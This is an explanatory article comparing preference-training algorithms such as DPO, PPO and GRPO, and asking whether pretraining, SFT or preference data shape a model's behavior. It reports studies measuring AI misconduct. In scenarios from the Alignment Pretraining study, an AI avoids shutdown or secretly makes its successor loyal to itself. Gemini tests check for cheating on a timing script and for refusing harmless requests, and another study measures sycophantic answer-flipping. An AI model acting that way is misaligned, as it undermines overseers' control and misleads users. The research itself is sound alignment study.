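Li also compared algorithms across model sizes. The table shows GSM8K accuracy. The last column uses the more flexible scorer, which accepts answers in other formats.

| Algorithm | 0.5B (%) | 1.5B (%) | 7B (%) | 7B, flexible scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
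| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO (token-level version) | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

At 1.5B, online training with GRPO led DPO by 8.9 points. Swamy and colleagues found a gap of similar size in summarization, but their online and offline runs used the same preference data and kind of loss. Li's GRPO was trained on whether its own new answers were correct, had no KL penalty and maximized a different objective from DPO's, and any of these differences could explain the lead. Online training also isn't reliably better. GRPO was slightly behind DPO at 0.5B, and two other online algorithms closely related to GRPO scored only 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5B.

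The ranking of the offline algorithms reverses with scale. SFT was best at 1.5B and worst at 7B, while SimPO went from last to first. Much of SimPO's rise comes from formatting, since under the flexible scorer it ranks fourth of five at 7B, while DPO ranks first. SFT ranks last at 7B under either scorer, so formatting doesn't explain the whole reversal.

Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, but trained all the weights of the smaller models. LoRA and full training gave similar results at 3B, so LoRA probably didn't cause the reversal. Li could not confirm this at 7B because full training needed more hardware than was available. Li also ran no online algorithm above 1.5B.

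These results come from a single author who tested mostly on mathematics, used models that Alibaba had already post-trained, and ran the variants at default settings. A developer who starts from a new base model and trains on human preferences might see a different ranking. The study's better-supported finding is that a ranking at one model size may not hold at another.

### Seventeen algorithms with one reward model

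Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared a wider range of algorithms, seventeen in all, including PPO. For each task, every algorithm started from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and used the same reward model. They tried 27 configurations of each algorithm, combining three learning rates, three KL weights and three values of a setting specific to that algorithm, for more than 3,500 runs in total. They ran DPO online, which removes one of its usual differences from PPO.

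A 7-billion-parameter judge model then compared each trained model with its SFT starting point on 200 prompts. The table shows some of the results. REINFORCE is a simple algorithm that raises the probability of sampled responses in proportion to their reward, here minus a baseline. DQN is an older method, known for its use in playing video games.

| Algorithm | Win rate, summarization (%) | Win rate, helpful and harmless dialogue (%) |
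|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| DQN | 35 | 42 |

Win rates on summarization range from 35% to 75%, so a common starting model and reward are not enough to make all algorithms give similar results. PPO and REINFORCE both maximize reward minus a KL penalty, yet their win rates differed by 10 or 11 points. Some of that gap may come from the penalty, because the best REINFORCE runs used half PPO's KL weight. Chance may also contribute, since the standard error of a difference between two win rates is nearly 5 points with 200 prompts.

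The judge adds more noise. Spangher and colleagues estimate that it was correct about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a true difference of ten points would appear as four, which would make the algorithms look more alike than they are. But a model that won every comparison would then score only about 70%, and GRPO scored 75%, so the mistakes weren't entirely random. The middle of the ranking is still too uncertain to interpret.

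PPO's ranking also conflicts with earlier work. Spangher and colleagues summarize experiments published in 2024 by Ivison and colleagues as showing that PPO slightly outperformed DPO on several benchmarks. Both studies could be right about their own setups, since either of two algorithms with the same optimum can apparently score higher, depending on the model, the reward and the tuning.

### Similarity without a shared objective

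SimPO and ORPO have no KL term and a different optimum from DPO's, but both scored slightly higher than DPO on ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2 in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. In mathematics on Qwen 2.5 14B, ORPO tied with DPO and SimPO finished 1.3 points behind. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO keep the reference policy in their losses, yet they trailed DPO by 1.7 to 3.9 points on ArenaHard. A pairwise algorithm that kept the reference but replaced DPO's log-ratio with a score based on a different divergence finished 4.4 points behind DPO in mathematics.

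A loss that includes the reference policy can still have a different optimum from DPO's, as NCA's does. If p is a response's win rate, the average NCA loss is lowest when β times the log-ratio equals log(2p). At β = 1, with pairs sampled from the reference, NCA's optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by twice its win rate. SFT on the preferred responses has the same optimum. In the running example, this optimum is (0.47, 0.37, 0.16), compared with (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) for DPO.

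Whether a loss compares the two responses predicted the results much better than whether the algorithm shares DPO's optimum. DPO and IPO have similar optima and scored close to each other on Llama 3.1 8B, which fits the shared-objective explanation. But SimPO and ORPO scored just as close to DPO, even though their optima are different. NCA's optimum is also different, but the SimPO and ORPO results suggest that this alone doesn't explain its lower scores.

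### Common data, a common start and coarse benchmarks

A shared starting model and shared pairs can make algorithms behave alike without a shared optimum. Differentiating the losses at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero, shows that DPO, IPO, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all move the model's weights in the same direction for a given pair:

∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Each loss multiplies this by a different constant, but the Adam optimizer that Gorbatovski and colleagues used rescales its steps and largely removes the difference. With the same batches and learning rate, the five algorithms therefore begin with almost the same update, although they don't all have the same optimum. They separate only as the scores move away from zero. SimPO and ORPO don't match this update exactly, because they average over tokens and weight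 the pairs differently, but they too raise the preferred response relative to the other.

The starting model affected scores more than the choice of pairwise algorithm. With the same SFT and preference data, DPO scored 11.4% on AlpacaEval 2 when it started from the 3B Llama model and 26.8% when it started from the 8B model. The four pairwise algorithms differed by only 0.9 points on the 3B model and 1.4 points on the 8B model. The amount of SFT mattered less. With 10% of the SFT conversations, all eight algorithms reached at least 95% of their full-set scores. A shared starting model can't explain the similarity alone, though, because most of the 8B model's ArenaHard performance came from preference training, which raised its score from 2.6% to about 20%.

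In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead kept the algorithm fixed and changed the data. They trained two SFT models with DPO on five public preference datasets and tested them on 14 benchmarks. The average score varied by 3.8 points between datasets for Llama 3.1 8B and by 2.5 points for Qwen 2.5 7B. Scores on individual benchmarks varied much more. For Llama, accuracy in following precise instructions ranged from 69.9% to 80.4%, and the share of HumanEval programming problems solved ranged from 59.2% to 70.7%. The datasets differ in size as well as content, so these differences can't be attributed to preference quality alone, but they show that changing the pairs can matter more than changing one well-tuned pairwise loss for another.

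Results from online and offline training have differed by about ten points in both summarization and mathematics, so that choice may matter more than the choice of pairwise loss. None of these comparisons measures the values a model expresses, and algorithms may differ there in other ways.

Some of the agreement is due to saturated benchmarks, such as summarization, where win rates are above 90%. ArenaHard has plenty of room for differences, and the pairwise and pointwise groups score differently on it.

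On the general tests of reasoning and common sense in Li's study, the algorithms' averages stayed within half a point of each other at 1.5B. At 7B they differed by only 0.71 points, around a starting score of 68.93%. These scores are far from the maximum, and results from Djuhera and colleagues show that scores on the same three tests can change. Across their five datasets, the average varied by 1.6 points for Qwen and 9.9 for Llama. Most of the variation on Llama came from a code-only dataset, which lowered the scores, but the other four still differed by 2.3 points. Li's algorithms therefore agreed because the mathematics training had barely changed the models, not because the tests couldn't detect a change.

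## Evidence that the starting model fixes the behavior

If the pretraining explanation is right, changing the pretraining text while keeping every later stage the same should change the finished assistant's behavior. Agreement between algorithms can't test this prediction, but researchers ran the experiment in 2026 and got the predicted result. However, other evidence suggests that SFT, rather than pretraining, fixes some of the behavior in place before preference training begins.

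### The claim that alignment is superficial

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known version of the pretraining explanation, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses. Three quarters came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest.

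Crowd workers rated the resulting model, LIMA, at least as good as GPT-4 in 43% of comparisons, and at least as good as DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a model trained from the same base on 52,000 examples. Only 13 of LIMA's training examples showed how to refuse a harmful request, yet it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Thirteen examples can't have taught it from scratch what counts as harmful, so it must have drawn on pretraining, though it may still have needed those examples to start refusing.

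*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared base and aligned models token by token. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, answered 1,000 prompts, and the researchers checked what the base model would have written at each token given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as greetings and connecting words, and the facts in the answers usually matched.

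These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model received the chat model's words at every step. The tokens that often differed include "sorry" and "cannot", and a single one can decide whether a response is a refusal. A base model that reads a harmful request followed by the start of an apology will probably continue with a refusal, but it might not have started the apology itself. The differences were also largest near the beginning of responses, where the choice of token most affects what follows.

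Lin and colleagues then built an assistant from a base model without further training. Their prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions and three sample exchanges in the style of a careful assistant, including safety disclaimers. In their tests, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B with this prompt matched or beat the tuned versions. These base models could therefore already produce good responses, but they needed the prompt to show them which kind to produce.

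### How the hypothesis has fared

Later work found limits to both results. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried URIAL on more base models with MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, the prompted models came close to the official tuned versions, but only Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, which Lin and colleagues had also tested, matched them. The prompted models did much worse on the second turn, perhaps because URIAL's examples all have a single turn.

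In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and found that task performance kept rising, following a power law. Fine-tuned models could also learn to use knowledge not in their pretraining data. They call the superficial alignment hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

Safe behavior may be one of the more superficial parts of alignment. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tests how much of the difference between a base model and an aligned one can be reproduced by changing the last layer, which predicts tokens. This change was enough for safety and avoiding toxic text, but a gap remained on mathematics and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. But if safe behavior needs so little change, post-training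 can easily add it to a model that lacks it.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis measurable. They look for the shortest program that brings a model to a given score, not counting the model's own weights. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of added weights. For the base version of Olmo3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems to 72.2%. Without a program, the base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

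Pretraining made high scores possible. The best result found for a randomly initialized Olmo3 7B was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. Post-training then made high scores much easier to reach. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score on GSM8K, but after post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte added little. These lengths are upper bounds, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general. Post-training also included training examples for GSM8K, which may account for part of the effect.

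Even in this form, the hypothesis does not settle where a model's values come from. "Tell users the truth" and "tell users what they want to hear" are about equally short, and a base model that can follow one can probably follow the other. A short program shows that pretraining made a behavior available, but pretraining probably made the opposite behavior available too. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and they use the term "adapting" rather than "aligning" to avoid confusion with AI safety.

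### Changing what the pretraining text says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether pretraining is a source of values by varying the pretraining text. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.

The first model was pretrained on unfiltered text. For the second, a blocklist removed about 9% of the pretraining text, consisting of documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two models received the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI takes the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's. The synthetic documents imitate news articles, research papers, science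 fiction and other genres.

To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to help write 4,174 scenarios, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned action always has some appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came mainly from articles, and the synthetic documents cover similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect generalizes.

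All four models then went through identical post-training. The SFT stage used 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, and the DPO stage used 270,000 preference pairs, including 26,000 on safety. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the rates when the models also had a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

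| Pretraining text | Base model, article scenarios (%) | Base model, textbook scenarios (%) | After SFT and DPO, article scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| AI documents removed | 31 | 22 | More than 9 |
| Misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 | Between 9 and 34 |
| Aligned AI added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

After the same SFT and DPO, the model trained on text about aligned AI was still 25 points better than the model trained on unfiltered data. Its low rate on the textbook scenarios suggests that it learned more than the right answers to familiar situations. Adding examples of good behavior also worked better than removing examples of bad behavior.

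The effect doesn't depend on early pretraining. Tice and colleagues also took a finished base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents about aligned AI. After post-training, its misalignment rate was only 2 points higher than that of the model trained on such documents throughout pretraining. It may be enough to train on the documents at some point before post-training, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model.

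The post-training may not have been a strong test of persistence. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic text and dangerous requests, while the scenarios were about deception, power-seeking and similar risks. Tice and colleagues suggest this mismatch explains why misalignment sometimes rose slightly after post-training. They also trained each model only once, used no reinforcement learning, and measured which of two actions a small model picks rather than what it would do in a realistic setting.

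The model pretrained on text about misaligned AI behaved worst before post-training but better than the unfiltered model afterward. This doesn't fit a simple account in which whatever pretraining teaches persists. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

### Why a shared optimum also predicts persistence

The persistence that Tice and colleagues found also follows from the shared-objective explanation, because the reference policy is a factor in π*. Suppose DPO brings two models with different reference policies to the optimum for the same reward. In any given scenario, the reward adds the same amount to each model's log-odds of choosing the aligned action, so the gap between their log-odds does not change.

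The base models' rates of 45% and 9% differ by 2.1 in log-odds, and the final rates of 34% and 9% differ by 1.65, so nearly four fifths of the measured gap remained. This comparison is rough because the rates are averages over many scenarios and the prompts differed between the two stages. The study is therefore good evidence that pretraining is a source of alignment, but it isn't evidence against a shared objective.

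Persistence through SFT is harder to explain this way, because the SFT loss has no reference policy. With enough data and training, SFT would bring all four models to the same distribution. Two million conversations weren't enough here, probably because few of them involved situations like those in the scenarios.

The formula also doesn't explain the recovery of the model trained on text about misaligned AI, because adding the same amount to two models' log-odds can't reverse their order. SFT may have reversed it before DPO began, or the models may have learned different things from the same pairs. The reversal could also be due to chance, since the two base models differed by only 6 points on the article scenarios and not at all on the textbook ones.

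### Gemini without reinforcement learning

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from June 2026, compares Gemini models that had only pretraining and SFT with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. An interpretability team made the SFT-only models by applying SFT, with Gemini's own data mixture, to pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

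The tests measured how often the models made the wrong choice in alignment dilemmas, detected that they were being evaluated, refused harmless requests, or responded unsafely to harmful ones. In another test, the team gave a model a programming problem with a timing script it couldn't edit and checked whether it cheated. The team also looked for unwanted behavior in responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The SFT-only and production models' scores were "remarkably similar" across these tests. The team, which had expected otherwise, concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT combined.

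This is better evidence about where behavior comes from than agreement between preference algorithms is, because a model that never had preference training can't have learned anything directly from the preferences.

It could still learn from them indirectly, through its SFT data. If some of the responses in that data came from an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning, SFT could pass on what that model had learned. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used SFT to train a model on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning. The new model matched the RL-trained model in accuracy and in how little it forgot.

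Another reader suggested that Google's safety training by reinforcement learning may be weak, in which case the finding would be about Gemini's training recipe rather than what reinforcement learning can do. The team cautions that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The comparison also starts after SFT, so it doesn't show how much of the behavior was already there after pretraining.

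### A flaw that appears during SFT

Comparing base models with their tuned versions can separate the effects of pretraining and tuning, and in one case almost all of the change came after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer because of an irrelevant cue. In the most familiar case, sycophancy, the user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is (C)" to a multiple-choice question. Other cues include irrelevant facts, wrongly labeled examples and a fake earlier reply from the model. A response counts as a flip if the model answers correctly without the cue but switches to the wrong answer the cue suggests.

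| Model | Flips, base version | Flips, tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | About 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | About 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | About 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | About 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | About 3,680 |

Four of the five base models rarely flipped. The exception was Qwen, whose developers had used tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. This may have introduced the flipping during pretraining, but Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this.

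Gupta and colleagues could follow the change through each stage of OLMo 2's training because the Allen Institute for AI released the intermediate checkpoints. Among questions the model could answer correctly without a cue, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, the largest change between any two released stages. The model's internal activations changed at the same time. A direction in them separates flips from resisted cues, and after SFT it was already close to the direction in the final model (cosine similarity 0.83).

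If researchers trained copies of this SFT checkpoint with several preference algorithms, all the resulting models might well be sycophantic. The starting model would be responsible, but researchers could easily mistake pretraining for the cause.

The stage-by-stage result comes from one model family, and the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Most of the cues didn't express the user's opinion, so part of the increase may reflect a general tendency of tuned models to rely more on whatever is in the prompt. The checkpoints don't show which SFT examples caused the change.

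The sycophancy result is compatible with the persistence that Tice and colleagues found. Their SFT data had little to do with their scenarios, so pretraining still mattered there. SFT probably overrides pretraining mainly where its examples relate to the behavior, even if only indirectly.

### How many weights change

Another argument for the pretraining explanation is that preference algorithms change a model too little to explain much of its behavior. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues provided the best-known evidence for this in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, which compares published models before and after training. Across seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed effectively the same. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

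The KL penalty had little effect on how many weights changed. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with a penalty and 68.8% without one. The training data mattered much more. DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged, while SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% unchanged. Preference algorithms therefore don't always make small updates, and SFT can make them too.

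The number format also explains much of the result. Training usually keeps a precise copy of each weight but runs the model with a rounded copy in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) shows that an update must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change the rounded copy. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004. A typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so it would take around 13 steps in the same direction to change the rounded weight. In the paper's GRPO runs, about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same.

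Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a 32-bit format and got models with identical performance but almost no unchanged weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a higher learning rate also removed most of the apparent sparsity. But at ordinary settings, using a count suited to bfloat16, they found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers still left 36% to 92% of the rounded weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the unchanged share falls as training continues.

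The starting model affects which weights training changes. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different developers had trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, any two models shared about 55% to 60% of the weights that either had changed, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* finds that models trained with reinforcement learning don't move in shared directions the way SFT models do, so two training runs can change many of the same weights and still teach the model different things.

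### How far the policy moves

The KL divergence is a better measure of change than a count of weights, because it compares what the models write. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. GRPO without a KL penalty matched SFT's accuracy on the new tasks, and the model lost much less of its earlier ability. To find out why, they compared four algorithms on the science questions. The two online algorithms reached a given accuracy with much less divergence from the starting model than the two offline ones, SFT and SimPO.

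Not all preference algorithms stay close to their starting model. In Song and colleagues' summarization experiments, DPO moved between 45 and 69 nats from its reference model. SimPO also diverged in Shenfeld and colleagues' test, but this may partly reflect the data, since the incorrect responses came from another model.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the online result with a theorem for rewards that are either 0 or 1. Under idealized conditions, online training without a penalty reaches the policy closest to the starting one among those that always earn the reward. If only responses 2 and 3 in the running example are correct, the closest policy that is always correct keeps the reference's ratio between them. That policy is (0, 0.75, 0.25), which is 0.92 nats from the reference. A policy that always gives response 3 is also always correct, but it is 2.30 nats away.

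The closest policy is also the limit of π* as β approaches zero. Online algorithms with no KL penalty may therefore end up near the optimum for a very small penalty. This extends the shared-objective explanation to some algorithms that seem to fall outside it, but only approximately, because the theorem assumes that training repeatedly keeps the policy's correct responses and refits the policy to them. With one adjustable score per response, ordinary gradient steps would instead favor the second response by more than three to one, because the policy samples it more often.

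### Whether a small change reveals the source

A small divergence can still reverse a behavior. In the earlier two-response example, raising the rate of good responses from 5% to 95% required a divergence of 2.65 nats. For a 200-token response, that averages 0.013 nats per token, so the two models might look nearly identical in a token-by-token comparison. A model could also diverge much more by changing its style, with no change in its honesty.

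The size of the weight change is even less informative. In a small image-classification experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. Forgetting was sometimes slight after large weight changes and sometimes occurred after small ones. If weight change is a poor guide to what a model has lost, it is probably also a poor guide to where the model's values came from.

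Most of these measurements also start from an SFT model, so even a tiny change wouldn't show whether the behavior came from pretraining or SFT. In Tülu 3 8B, DPO left 81% of the weights effectively unchanged, but SFT had left only about 7% unchanged.

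## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

Because agreement between algorithms doesn't show where a behavior came from, an experiment has to vary one of the possible sources. *Alignment Pretraining* varied the pretraining text. Another experiment could reverse the labels, so that training favors the responses people rejected. When researchers did this in 2025, PPO, DPO and SimPO gave very different results from the same starting model and preference pairs.

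### Why adding algorithms doesn't help

Suppose researchers use several algorithms to train two base models, A and B, with normal labels and, separately, with reversed labels. They then measure how often each trained model gives a good response. The scores below are invented, and each is an average over the algorithms, which finish within 2 points of each other in all four combinations of base model and labels.

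| Condition | If pretraining dominates (%) | If preference data dominate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base A, normal labels | 90 | 90 |
| Base A, reversed labels | 88 | 42 |
| Base B, normal labels | 40 | 86 |
| Base B, reversed labels | 38 | 38 |

Changing the base model moves the score by 50 points if pretraining dominates, but by only 4 if the preference data dominate. Reversing the labels moves it by 2 points in the first case and 48 in the second. The spread across algorithms is the same in both cases. Researchers who trained only base A with normal labels would therefore get about 90% either way, however many algorithms they tested. One more run, with either reversed labels or the other base model, would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

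Most benchmark comparisons of preference algorithms cover only one condition in this sense. Some, such as *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, also vary model size but keep the direction of the labels fixed.

### What each explanation predicts

| Change to the experiment | Shared-objective explanation | Pretraining explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the labels | Every algorithm moves as far from the reference as before, in the opposite direction | Every algorithm stays near its earlier result |
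| Change the base model | Results change, unless strong preferences swamp the difference | Results follow the base model |
| Lower β | Every algorithm with the shared optimum moves further from the reference | Little changes |
| Train to convergence | Gaps between algorithms with the shared optimum shrink | Results stay close to the reference however long training lasts |
| Use an algorithm with another optimum | Its results differ | Its results are similar |
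| Compare response distributions | The algorithms match each other and π* | The algorithms match each other and the reference |

Reversing the labels is especially informative because its effect on π* can be derived exactly. If people prefer one response with probability p, reversing the labels changes p to 1 − p, which flips the sign of every score gap under the Bradley-Terry model. The optimum becomes π_ref · exp(−r/β), normalized. Normal and reversed labels therefore shift the reference's log-odds between two responses by equal amounts in opposite directions. The average of the two results is the reference's log-odds, and half their difference is the contribution of the preferences.

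In the earlier two-response example, one model started at 90% good responses and another at 5%, and both ended at 95%. With reversed labels, the first would fall to 81% and the second to about 0.015%.

Label reversal is harder to interpret with ordinary preference data because the preferred response is usually better in several ways. A model trained on reversed labels may become careless and unclear as well as dishonest. Pairs that differ mainly in the behavior of interest reduce this problem. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) uses reversal as a control to test whether preference labels can carry hidden signals. It trains models with SFT on either the preferred or the rejected responses, and with DPO on either normal or reversed labels. An effect that appeared in the same direction with both sets of labels would come from the training procedure.

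Reversing only some of the labels weakens the preferences gradually. If 20% of labels flip at random, a 73% majority falls to 64% and the score gap falls from 1 to 0.57. If half flip, the gap is zero and π* is the reference policy. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested partial flipping and found that DPO and SimPO deteriorated fastest, while variants designed for noisy labels held up better. But it measured how accurately models told preferred from rejected responses and how often they won against the SFT model. Both measure what preference training adds, so we learn little from them about behavior the model already had.

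Changing the base model is more useful for locating the source of a behavior than for explaining why algorithms agree, because the shared optimum also depends on π_ref. Lowering β and training for longer test whether the algorithms are near that optimum. Comparing the policies' distributions can test this too, even though nobody can compute π* for a language model. If a PPO policy and a DPO policy have both reached π*, then for any two responses to the same prompt, β times the difference between their log-ratios, log(π/π_ref), should be the same under both policies.

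### Measuring a model's stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of label reversal across algorithms in *Value Drifts*. They tracked models' stances on contested topics through SFT and preference training. They fine-tuned each of four base models (Llama 3 3B and 8B, Qwen3 4B and 8B) separately on two datasets. WildChat provided about 256,000 examples from real chatbot conversations, and Alpaca about 47,000 synthetic examples of everyday tasks.

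To measure stances, the researchers asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93% of 25,000 answers.

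This measure gives more information about the response distribution than a benchmark score does, because it distinguishes three kinds of answer without treating any of them as correct. But it still gives the same label to very different answers, such as opposing immigration for economic reasons and opposing it for cultural reasons.

For Llama 3B, SFT on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, mostly within the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca raised it by 1 point and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Both versions started from the same base model, so the choice of SFT data alone made a 37-point difference in neutrality. For Qwen3 4B, the difference was 31 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's effect to GPT-3.5, which wrote the dataset's answers and tended to avoid taking sides.

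### Stances under ordinary preference data

The researchers then trained the SFT models with PPO, DPO and SimPO. With all three algorithms, training on UltraFeedback largely preserved the stances set by SFT. The table shows the change in support in percentage points.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change action | +20 | +1 | +27 |

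Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which is reasonable for most of the table but not for the 27-point rise in support for climate action. Another standard dataset, HH-RLHF, gave similar results.

They suspected that the data were responsible, and found that the two responses in a pair often differed in style or tone but rarely in stance. Both explanations then predict that the stances will stay the same. If stance doesn't affect which response wins, supportive and opposing responses score about the same, and π* keeps the reference's balance between them. So the agreement among the three algorithms is not evidence that preference training can't change a stance. Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini models behave much the same with and without reinforcement learning might have a similar cause, if that training rarely rewards the behaviors in question.

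### Pairs that take opposite sides

To separate the effects of the algorithms from those of the data, the researchers built a dataset of strongly contrasting responses. They took 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one supportive and one opposed response to each. They labeled the supportive response as preferred in one set of runs and the opposed response as preferred in the other. The table shows how far each algorithm moved the model toward the preferred stance on immigration, in percentage points.

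| Starting model | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, WildChat | Support | 0 | 53 | 15 |
| Llama 3B, WildChat | Oppose | 8 | 46 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Support | −4 | 56 | 7 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Oppose | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Alpaca | Support | 7 | 28 | 6 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | 37 | 26 | −2 |

The Alpaca rows have no model label because the paper reports the same 198 changes for both Llama 3B and Qwen3 4B. One set is probably a copying error, and it is unclear which model the numbers describe.

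When training started from the WildChat model, DPO shifted stances a lot, SimPO shifted them less, and PPO barely shifted them. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values learned in SFT, but their Alpaca results don't support this as a general rule. With reversed labels, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 37 points, more than DPO did, and it shifted stances more than DPO on 8 of the 11 topics.

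The table shows the effect of the labels in points. As in the invented example, this is the support in a normal run minus the support in the matching reversed run.

| Starting model | Topics | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, WildChat | Immigration | 2 | 59 | 21 |
| Llama 3B, WildChat | Average of all 11 | 2 | 47 | 22 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Immigration | −3 | 80 | 15 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Average of all 11 | −2 | 54 | 22 |
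| Alpaca | Immigration | 42 | 46 | 15 |
| Alpaca | Average of all 11 | 36 | 29 | 13 |

In the runs from WildChat, stances stay close to the starting model's under PPO but follow the preference data under DPO. In the runs from Alpaca, the labels shift the stances by similar amounts under both algorithms. How much a starting model fixes a behavior therefore depends on the preference algorithm and its settings.

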